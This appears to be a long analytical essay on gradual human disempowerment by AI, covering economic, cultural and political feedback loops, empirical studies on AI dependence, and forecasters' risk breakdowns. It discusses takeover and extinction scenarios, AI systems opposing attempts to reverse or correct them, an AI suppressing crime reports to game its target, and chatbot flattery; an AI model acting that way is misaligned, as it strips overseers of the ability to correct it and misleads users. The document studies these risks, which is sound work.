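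The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The order of events therefore seems important, and a country with strong courts and fair elections may be able to secure people's claims on AI income before their labour loses its value. Oil states are an imperfect guide, because even the richest still need human police, soldiers and officials.

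In relative disempowerment, the state might run hospitals and pensions better than ever. People would still vote, but ministers wouldn't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. In absolute disempowerment, the state would stop meeting people's needs or would treat people as a threat. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to "cattle in an industrial farm".

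### How losses in one area weaken defences in another

People have used each of three systems, the economy, culture and politics, to correct the other two. Voters can tax companies, customers can boycott them, and a change in moral attitudes can lead to new laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections would weaken together, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects how people vote and what they buy.

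Suppose a delivery company replaces its drivers with AI. It no longer faces strikes, and it has more profit to spend on lobbying. The government depends more on the company's taxes and less on the drivers'. When the drivers campaign for a levy on automated deliveries, the company threatens to move abroad and pays for persuasive AI-written content about cheap parcels. The levy fails, which gives other companies even more reason to automate. At every stage, people lose influence over one system that they needed to defend their influence over another.

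Some parts of this can happen without AI. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to introduce new rules. But lobbying doesn't always work, and companies don't all want the same thing. A supermarket needs customers with money to spend, so it might support the levy if the payments went to former drivers. The spiral is strongest when the companies gaining power sell mostly to other companies and would lose little if the public became poor.

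### What would make the loss permanent

People can hand over a task and still have control over it. Airline passengers don't fly the plane, but they can choose another airline, and their government can ground an unsafe model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose the practical ability to challenge important decisions and change how AI is used, and they must have no realistic way of getting it back. Both conditions could be met even if parliaments and boards kept their formal authority.

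Clarke gives five reasons people might not reverse course. Each company or government may fear falling behind if it stops using AI. Powerful people who benefit may block new rules. It may be unclear whether things are getting worse, because the measurable results look good. Society may come to depend on the AI systems, and the systems themselves may oppose attempts to change them. Clarke thinks that competition, vested interests and uncertainty could delay repairs, while dependence and opposition from AI could make the damage permanent. Shah, in his summary of the post, also expected dependence and opposition to matter most.

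There are historical precedents both for people becoming dependent on a new way of life and for competition pushing them to adopt new technology. Farming arguably made life worse for the average person, but it fed more people, and over time they lost the skills to live by hunting and gathering, so nobody had to stop them from going back. In New Zealand, each Maori chief needed guns because rivals had them. Trade with the British made Maori people better off at first, but the British later used manipulation, confiscation and war to extend their control.

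Farming locked people into a way of life without any hostile party, but people still ran the farms. The Maori lost control of their future to others who had aims of their own. This difference matters for goal-directed AI. Dependence alone may therefore stop people from switching a system off, but it doesn't stop them from redirecting it. For example, modern cities can't survive without electricity, yet voters and regulators still decide how companies generate it.

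To lose that ability too, people would have to lose either their understanding of the systems or their power over them. In a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangers involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. He went further in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, arguing that once AI systems do nearly everything, people have no other options and the systems could stop anyone from undoing the change. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want it undone. In this account, the AI systems' own aims make the loss permanent.

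### Which steps need goal-directed AI

Kulveit and colleagues assume that no AI systems coordinate to seize power. This assumption is less demanding than the weak reading of "no goal-directed AI", because it allows individual systems to pursue things their operators never wanted. Duvenaud's version, in which the systems follow their operators' goals, satisfies the weak reading. The table applies both readings to the main steps of the argument.

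| Step | Possible under the weak reading? | Possible under the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people in routine jobs | Yes | Yes |
| AI replaces managers, senior officials and authors | Yes | Only partly |
| AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively than people did | Yes, if its operators want the rewards | In some cases |
| Companies use their new wealth to influence politics and culture | Yes | Yes |
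| People can no longer reverse the change | Perhaps, through dependence | Perhaps, through dependence |
| Humanity dies out as machines take the resources it needs | Doubtful | Possible in principle |

Machines can replace people in routine jobs without planning anything. One that sorts parcels by postcode, for example, does exactly what its owner wants. A language model could also write a pop song in one pass without comparing possible outcomes. But managing a company involves deciding whether to open a factory or enter a new market by weighing what would happen in each case. A network might learn to make such decisions instantly, as the network that plays chess without searching does, but it would probably perform poorly in situations unlike those in its training. An economy that no longer needed human managers would almost certainly use some systems that search through possible outcomes.

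Even simple media software can fail the strict reading. A video site that predicts how long someone would watch each of 50 clips, then plays the one with the longest predicted time, fails because it compares predicted results at runtime. A site that always played the most popular clip would pass. Both sites would satisfy the weak reading, because their owners want people to keep watching, even if viewers later regret it.

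Christiano's 2019 story fits the weak reading poorly. The mayor asked for less reported crime but wanted a safer city, so an AI that suppresses reports is pursuing something its operator didn't want. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim avoids this problem only when the operator wants the harmful reward, as a tobacco company wants to sell cigarettes.

The early stages of the argument therefore fit the strict reading, but little of the later stages does unless systems that don't search are remarkably capable. Nearly everything up to the point where people can't reverse the change fits the weak reading. This makes gradual disempowerment the most serious candidate so far for an existential risk that satisfies the weak reading.

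### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Christiano and Shulman's objection to the production web, that well-aligned AI would warn people in time, applies here too. 80,000 Hours lists help from advanced AI as one reason to think the problem may solve itself. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that gradual disempowerment is "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve". A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that helps people notice its mistakes and correct it.

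That commenter was replying to someone who thought current technical plans were necessary but not sufficient, because nobody knows what to do once the technical part succeeds. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects gradual disempowerment by default, even if every AI is aligned to its user, because people will voluntarily give AI more and more power. He also doubts that humans would survive it for long.

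A correct warning doesn't change the incentives, so company boards may knowingly ignore it, as the directors do in Critch's production web. But good advisers could also draft an agreement between two rival companies, work out how each could check that the other was keeping it, and suggest a law that binds their competitors too. AI might make such bargains much easier. Duvenaud replies, in his interview with Wiblin, that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as they have with world wars. He also thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise a coup or an effective protest, in which case the best advisers would work for the people who least need protection.

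The objection is strong against versions of the scenario in which nobody notices the change until it is too late, but weaker against versions in which everyone can see the race. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether AI improves people's ability to make binding agreements faster than it increases the pressure to compete, and there is little evidence on that yet.

Others doubt that AI would stay partly aligned long enough for people to lose influence gradually. If people can trust their AI systems, they will use them to build better-aligned ones and to repair institutions that have started to drift from human interests. If they can't, the systems may take control outright long before then. But this assumes that better alignment means alignment with people in general. A company would use a better-aligned AI to serve its own interests more faithfully, which might speed up the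 drift.

### Would human owners stay in control?

The calculation about wages raises another difficulty for the argument. If AI systems obey their owners and all the owners are human, then humans still decide what the economy is for. Some people might lose everything, but humanity as a whole wouldn't be disempowered. The danger would be a small group of people gaining power over everyone else.

Defenders reply that ownership can become a formality. In 80,000 Hours' account, a board that overrules its AI may see the company's share price collapse, because the AI had a much better business strategy. Investors would learn not to elect directors who interfered. This shows that exercising control could become expensive, but shareholders would still have that control. Those who follow the AI's advice because they want higher profits are getting what they want, and if they came to want something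 else badly enough, they could accept lower profits to get it.

Owners would lose control more completely if they stopped understanding what they owned. For example, an heiress's fortune might be in a trust that an AI manages. The AI answers every question truthfully and will spend more on hospitals if she asks, but the trust owns thousands of companies that trade in products she has never heard of. She can't tell whether the companies as a whole are making the world better or worse, so she doesn't know what else to ask for. An obedient AI that could explain the main consequences in plain language would give her much of that control back, so this reply depends on how good the advisers are.

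Whether a few families or a group of machines control the future may make little difference to someone without any capital, but it affects how one classifies the risk. Rule by a few rich humans fits the weak reading, but a forecaster might call it misuse, or might not count it as an existential catastrophe. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, warns against treating every loss of control alike, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democratic public losing control of one.

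### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main complaint is that the argument leaves out almost all politics. Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, describe feedback that makes the danger worse but say little about feedback that would slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new political parties. They seem to treat people as onlookers while society moves towards catastrophe.

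Jedlička finds this implausible given how people have responded to new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters. He imagines a future conflict between "AI loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

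Countries would also take different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social insurance, China's Communist Party keeps a tight hold on companies and public debate, and the United States leaves much more to the market. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global, permanent loss of influence, but Jedlička argues that uneven adoption makes it more likely that some countries will slow down, reverse course or fight over AI.

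These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose influence steadily, but the historical examples are less reassuring than they look. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had some power because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI removes that kind of power, so resistance would work best early, when the threat still looks remote. They also expect automated security forces to keep later revolts under control. A country that protects its workers could still face pressure from rivals that don't.

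Time may also be short. Wiblin (2026), in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that Christiano used his 2026 Hinton Lectures to predict much faster gains in AI capability in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research. Institutions that need decades to adapt would then have only a few years. Fast progress also makes it more likely that a sudden event, such as a takeover by a misaligned system or a war, would happen before people gradually lost influence. Mowshowitz takes gradual disempowerment very seriously, but describes it as what happens "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first".

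### From lost influence to extinction

Clarke notes that AI doesn't directly cause human extinction in the first half of Christiano's story, so that scenario counts as an existential risk only if people become stuck in a much worse world than they could have had. He adds that it isn't clear how bad that world would be.

80,000 Hours points out that some versions might look like a utopia, in which people live happily in a society run by benevolent AI systems. Some people might freely choose such a future, while others would think humanity had wasted most of its potential, especially if the machines that inherited the world were not conscious. Whether relative disempowerment is an existential catastrophe therefore depends partly on what people value, so two forecasters who expected the same future could give different figures for existential risk.

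Absolute disempowerment is easier to recognise as a catastrophe but harder to reach. For humanity to die out, machines would have to take the land, energy or water that people need, with nobody able to stop them. Critch's idea of industrial dehumanization also ends this way. As with the production web, it is difficult to see why companies would do this while they still obeyed human owners. Christiano's point about how little it would cost to keep people alive also applies here. If keeping people alive took 5 per cent of an economy's output, it would take only 0.5 per cent after the economy grew tenfold, as long as the cost of what people need didn't rise.

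The most likely way around this is for the machines to stop having human owners in any meaningful sense. Automated companies might then compete with people for resources, as they do late in the production web scenario. Such a company has no operator whose goals its AI could share, so the weak reading barely applies. Bales argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

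80,000 Hours says it is "very uncertain" how likely the various scenarios are, partly because they are hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. They are easiest to separate from it in a future where people live comfortably but no longer decide much, and the closer the outcome is to extinction, the harder this becomes.

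## What has been measured of people handing work and decisions to AI

Most of the evidence about AI concerns use, and some concerns dependence. Very little concerns lost influence, which the gradual disempowerment argument predicts. For example, a woman who takes the bus to work uses the service, and if she sells her car, she depends on it. She still has influence because she can complain to the council, which can make the bus company restore a cancelled route. She loses that influence only when nobody can make the company change anything.

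### Conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

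A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks the AI to settle every moral question gives it a chance to replace her values with its own, whether or not it does. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of disempowerment.

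Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At least moderate potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

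The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message the AI had written. They then expressed regret, with typical remarks such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

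The rates of severe potential could be too high or too low. When the researchers checked the larger model against human raters, over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case counts as a match even if the model rated it severe. Suppose 1 per cent of all conversations were moderate and the model rated one in twenty of those as severe. That error alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05 per cent, two-thirds of the rate reported for distorted beliefs.

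The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval was also above average for conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average for those in which they had acted against their values. A company that relies on ratings may therefore detect harm that users notice but reinforce harm that they don't.

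Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations over that year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. New models came out around then, but the people who chose to leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Users who say they can't get through the day without Claude depend on it, and some other users suffered real harm. But *Who's in Charge?* examined single conversations with one company's product, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state. The paper describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything it measured.

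It is unclear whether these harms involved goal-directed AI. If Claude flatters users because flattery won approval in training, it resembles the email assistant that learned to make people nervous. That case would fail the weak reading, because Anthropic didn't want the flattery, but could pass the strict one if Claude replied without comparing outcomes. The researchers tested part of this explanation with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

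### Doctors' skill when the AI is off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the AI ran only on some days, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare doctors' unassisted work before and after they had become used to the AI.

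Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of 27.6 years in practice. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

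Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once the AI was in use, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The clinics didn't randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the difference.

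*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
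|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent.

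*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is also evidence against deskilling. It compared 4,712 matched patients at a single centre over three years, during which half of the examination rooms had AI. Adenoma detection did not decline in the rooms without AI.

Later studies have not confirmed the Polish result, so it remains a warning. Even if it is right, it shows dependence rather than lost influence, because a hospital can switch the AI off, as the Norwegian hospitals did. *Who's in Charge?* similarly notes that people who rely on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars but still choose where to go. Software that marks suspicious patches in an image fits both readings of "no goal-directed AI".

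### Jobs and pay

Chatbots can do much of the work in call centres, so it makes sense to look for job losses there. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, cites official US counts of 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 more recently, a fall of 3.7 per cent. A consultancy quoted in the magazine thinks the true fall is closer to 10 per cent. It still expects employers to fill over 750,000 vacancies a year, because many workers leave.

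In the Philippines, by contrast, employment in the call centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of that period came before modern chatbots, so the increase doesn't show how fast the sector has grown since they appeared.

Both trends can be real if companies are cutting jobs at home and sending some of the remaining work to cheaper countries. If so, the fall in American employment overstates how much work AI has taken over. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that American firms are still hiring abroad. AI could also make service so much cheaper that companies offer more of it and need more people for the difficult calls.

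Studies of a wider range of jobs also disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, even after the researchers allowed for changes affecting whole firms. Employment did not fall similarly among older workers in the same occupations.

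In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 per cent. An average across all ages could hide losses among young people. The records also end in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

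Labour's share of income bears more directly on the disempowerment argument, because pay reflects how much the economy needs people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put this share at 53.8 per cent for non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The average from 1947 to 2000 was about 64 per cent. Most of the fall came before chatbots existed, and economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms. Nobody has yet isolated the part of the fall that AI caused.

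These figures show that employers use AI and that some workers may be losing bargaining power, but not that people as a whole have lost influence over the economy. Human managers chose to automate, and governments can still tax the profits. The job loss also doesn't require goal-directed AI. A chatbot that looks up a refund policy counts as non-goal-directed under both readings, but an agent that compares several ways to settle a complaint doesn't under the strict one.

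### Music that few people hear

The music streaming service Deezer received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads at the peak, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening. Deezer gave similar figures in October, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

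Even that small share overstates how much people listen to AI music, because fraudsters upload tracks and use bots to play them to collect royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent of all streams. If AI tracks made up 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music would be 0.3 per cent of the total.

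These figures don't show that people dislike AI music, because Deezer excludes every AI track it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer says this is why so few people hear them. People might listen to the tracks much more on a service that recommended them. Deezer also can't count AI tracks that its detector misses.

AI music's share of listening has grown despite the exclusion. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* reported a share of about 0.5 per cent when AI tracks made up 28 per cent of uploads. Fraud may account for much of the increase.

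So far, Deezer's data show heavy use of AI to make music but little sign that people have lost influence over what spreads. One company changed a rule, and most of the new AI music reached almost nobody. Song generators can meet both readings of "no goal-directed AI", but recommendation software, which has more power over what people hear, can fail the strict one.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is handing authority to AI in stages. In October 2026 the state approved a one-year pilot in which an AI made by Nolla Health can issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment. The service costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

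The AI can't invent a treatment. It uses photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health to choose from a list of approved options, all of which go on the skin. The pilot is open only to adults and doesn't cover severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
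2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews only a sample each week.

Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's prescriptions are wrong and the doctor recognises every mistake. In the first stage, no patient receives a wrong prescription. In the second, about five patients do, but the doctor finds out within about a day. In the third, a doctor who checks 50 prescriptions a week has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) of finding at least one mistake in that week's sample. That schedule may be acceptable for acne cream but would be much riskier for heart medicine.

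Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure may overstate the AI's accuracy if the clinicians saw its recommendations before making their own decisions. In his comments on the Polish study, the computer scientist Allan Tucker warned that a doctor may find it safer to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend a mistake. If so, a high rate of agreement could lead officials to loosen supervision when doctors had already stopped checking the AI's recommendations closely.

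In an earlier pilot, agreed in January 2026, Utah let an AI made by the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, again with supervision that loosens in stages. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The state continued it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in future, and Nolla did work with the board before its own launch.

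Doctronic's pilot has also moved slowly. Doctors were still reviewing the AI's work after five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and Utah had begun an independent review.

The medical board failed to stop one pilot but seems to have gained a role in the next. Individual doctors will lose their say over some acne prescriptions. The state keeps its power over the whole arrangement, which ends on 5 October 2027. Federal law may also limit the arrangement. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, questions whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal approval, which a state can't waive.

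Nolla's AI passes the weak reading if it tries to choose what its operators would want. It passes the strict reading if it only matches a face to a treatment, but fails if it predicts how well each treatment would work and picks the best one.

### Indicators that could give early warning

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income and measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. Labour's share is easy to obtain, but it would be a poor warning sign by itself because it was falling long before AI could have caused it. It would help to also track the income ordinary people receive from shares and other capital, since that income could make up for falling wages.

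*Who's in Charge?* recommends monitoring four conditions in individual users: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability. Signs of actual harm became more common as each condition became more severe. Rising reliance could be a warning sign of growing dependence, but users could become very dependent on a chatbot while people kept full control of governments and companies.

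How often people overrule an AI is closer to a measure of influence, but hard to interpret. If Utah's doctors rejected 4 per cent of prescriptions this year and 1 per cent next year, the AI might have improved or the doctors might have stopped checking. Airports test whether baggage screeners are still paying attention by occasionally adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray screen. Utah could slip known mistakes into the prescriptions that doctors review. If doctors caught nine in ten of these at first and five in ten a year later, supervision would have weakened, even if the AI was making fewer mistakes.

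Regular trials without AI would show whether people could still take over. The last stage of the Norwegian study was in effect such a trial, and a bank or tax office could run one for a day. The most direct indicator would be the time and money needed to reverse a decision after the responsible people order it. Utah could probably end its acne pilot within days, because patients can still see a doctor. If ending it took a year in 2030 because clinics no longer employed enough doctors, people would have lost influence even if every prescription had been correct.

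## How individual researchers divide their estimates of AI risk

Nobody can calculate the chance of an existential catastrophe from everyday cases such as call centre jobs or acne prescriptions, so estimates of how much of the risk needs no goal-directed AI rely on people's judgement. Most people who publish an estimate give a single number, but a few have split theirs by type of scenario. In three of these breakdowns, between half and three-quarters of the risk lies outside AI takeover or loss of control. That part also includes terrorism, coups and people who would welcome humanity's replacement, so the share that needs neither malice nor goal-directed AI is smaller.

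### Two ways to work out a share

A labelled share depends on where a forecaster files each scenario, while a counterfactual share depends on what would happen if one cause were removed. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a measure that fits the counterfactual kind in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. It applies to risk factors, which the reference entry *Existential risk factor* defines as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A factor's contribution is

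total risk now − total risk if the factor were at its minimum

Ord's example is war between great powers. He put total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, and guessed that about a tenth of it would disappear if people knew the great powers would not fight. By his estimates, great-power war therefore contributes about 1.7 percentage points. The war need not destroy humanity itself to add to the total. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* explains that it affects several other risks at once. For example, it could lead a government to develop a deadlier virus.

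The same method works for AI racing. The figures in this table are invented.

| | With racing | Without racing |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 12% | 4% |
| Other structural catastrophe | 8% | 2% |
| Total | 20% | 6% |

With racing, the total risk is 20 points, of which 60 per cent is labelled as takeover and 40 per cent as everything else. If no AI were goal-directed, the 12 points of takeover risk would disappear, a drop of 60 per cent. If nobody raced, the total would fall to 6 points, a drop of 70 per cent. These reductions add up to 130 per cent because 8 of the points need both racing and goal-directed AI, so they are counted twice. Removing both causes would leave 2 points, a drop of 90 per cent.

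Removing a cause of risk is also different from learning that it is absent. Ord makes this distinction for climate change in a later essay, where he says that efforts to cut emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions showed that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, a treaty that ended racing would give developers more time for safety. But if companies turned out not to be racing, that might be because powerful AI was still far away, which would be another reason to estimate a lower risk.

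Conditional probabilities can't distinguish these cases. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if racing makes catastrophe more likely, then learning of a catastrophe also makes it more likely that there was a race. That is true whichever one causes the other. Estimating a counterfactual share requires judging what would happen if someone stopped the race, and most published breakdowns don't include that judgement.

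### Takeover as about half of the risk

In 2023, Paul Christiano published one of the most detailed breakdowns. His total is the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later | 7% |
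| Most people die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano's examples of the last category were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 percentage points in his total, and the other 24 make up 52 per cent of it.

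The total surprised some readers. Earlier that year, the blogger Scott Alexander had listed Christiano's estimate of AI risk as 10 to 20 per cent, and one commenter on the breakdown had also thought his estimate was closer to 20 than 50. Both figures are close to his estimate for takeover alone. Christiano said he wouldn't call it dying "from AI" if AI sped up technological change and something else then killed people. A forecaster who applied that rule to all 24 points would conclude that takeover accounts for all AI risk.

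The 9 points for other deaths may also be too high. They represent the chance that more than half of humanity dies, but Christiano added them to his total as if such a disaster would always be irreversible, which he acknowledged in the comments was imprecise. After a war that killed 60 per cent of people, for example, the survivors might rebuild. If only 3 of the 9 points represented irreversible disasters, the total would be 40 per cent and the share outside takeover would be 45 per cent.

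Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent another. Only his 15 per cent estimate for takeover by AI that humans build was related to his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. He had thought only in passing about the other estimates, including those that matter most for structural risk.

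Another commenter gave takeover 24 per cent and misuse about 7 per cent, but left a third of the probability unassigned because the future might not fit any of the categories. Misuse makes up about 22 per cent of the risk this commenter classified. If the unassigned third consisted entirely of catastrophes without a takeover, those catastrophes and misuse would together make up over 60 per cent of the total risk.

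Christiano and the commenter agreed fairly closely about AI takeover but disagreed more about how easily the world could go permanently wrong without it. The commenter thought the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano thought it was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against other failures, because nothing would correct them. For example, people would probably fight a policy that was starving them, but they might be quite content with an unwise law that bound all future generations, so nobody would try to repeal it while they still could.

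### Extinction with obedient machines

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gave an 85 per cent chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI. He assigned 35 percentage points to people losing control of one of the first few AGI systems. The other 50, or 59 per cent of his total, went to industrial dehumanization, in which people gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and then die out.

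The process resembles the production web. Critch's "machine economy" consists of the industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction and freight. The human economy, which includes healthcare, farming and education, shrinks relative to it until pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict kills everyone. Critch expected most of this risk to arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

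Critch thinks human owners would let obedient machines do this because some owners won't mind. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting that machines will replace humanity, even if humans go extinct within one's own lifetime. He expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it, until AI replaces them too.

Their motives vary. An executive might care only about the next few years' profits, as some oil executives ignore global warming. Someone else might think humanity deserves to die for what it has done to other species, or see AI systems as humanity's children. People with different motives could still work together without having to tell one another their reasons.

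Better technical control of AI wouldn't solve this problem, because the machines would already be obeying their owners. Industrial dehumanization can therefore fit the weak reading of "no goal-directed AI", but machines that could run a whole economy probably wouldn't fit the strict one.

Critch's evidence for successionism comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. The people he spoke to aren't a representative sample, and a researcher who says in conversation that humanity should make way for AI might behave quite differently when faced with a real decision.

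To avoid double counting, Critch includes a case in the 35 points if people first lose control of an AI system, even if it then kills them by expanding its own industries. The 50 points cover only cases without such an earlier loss of control.

The order of the two dangers affects the counterfactual share. Humanity survives the first, loss of control, in 65 per cent of cases and then dies out in 50 of those 65, a conditional risk of 77 per cent. If a perfect technical fix prevented all loss of control, and the worlds it saved then faced the same 77 per cent risk, total risk would fall only from 85 to 77 per cent. Loss of control would therefore have a labelled share of 41 per cent but a counterfactual share of about 10 per cent. Preventing industrial dehumanization instead would remove all 50 points, or 59 per cent of the total.

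The counterfactual shares here add up to less than 100 per cent because many of the people saved from the first danger would die from the second, whereas in the racing example they added up to more because some catastrophes needed two causes. The same correction applies to Christiano's figures. If the worlds saved from takeover faced his other dangers at the usual rate, preventing takeover would cut his total from 46 to about 31 per cent, not to 24.

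One commenter doubted that Critch's two routes to extinction were separate. The commenter argued that an AI would need very powerful technology to kill everyone within a decade. Even if people kept control of their AI, someone would probably use that technology to kill everyone, deliberately or by accident, before the slower process of industrial dehumanization could.

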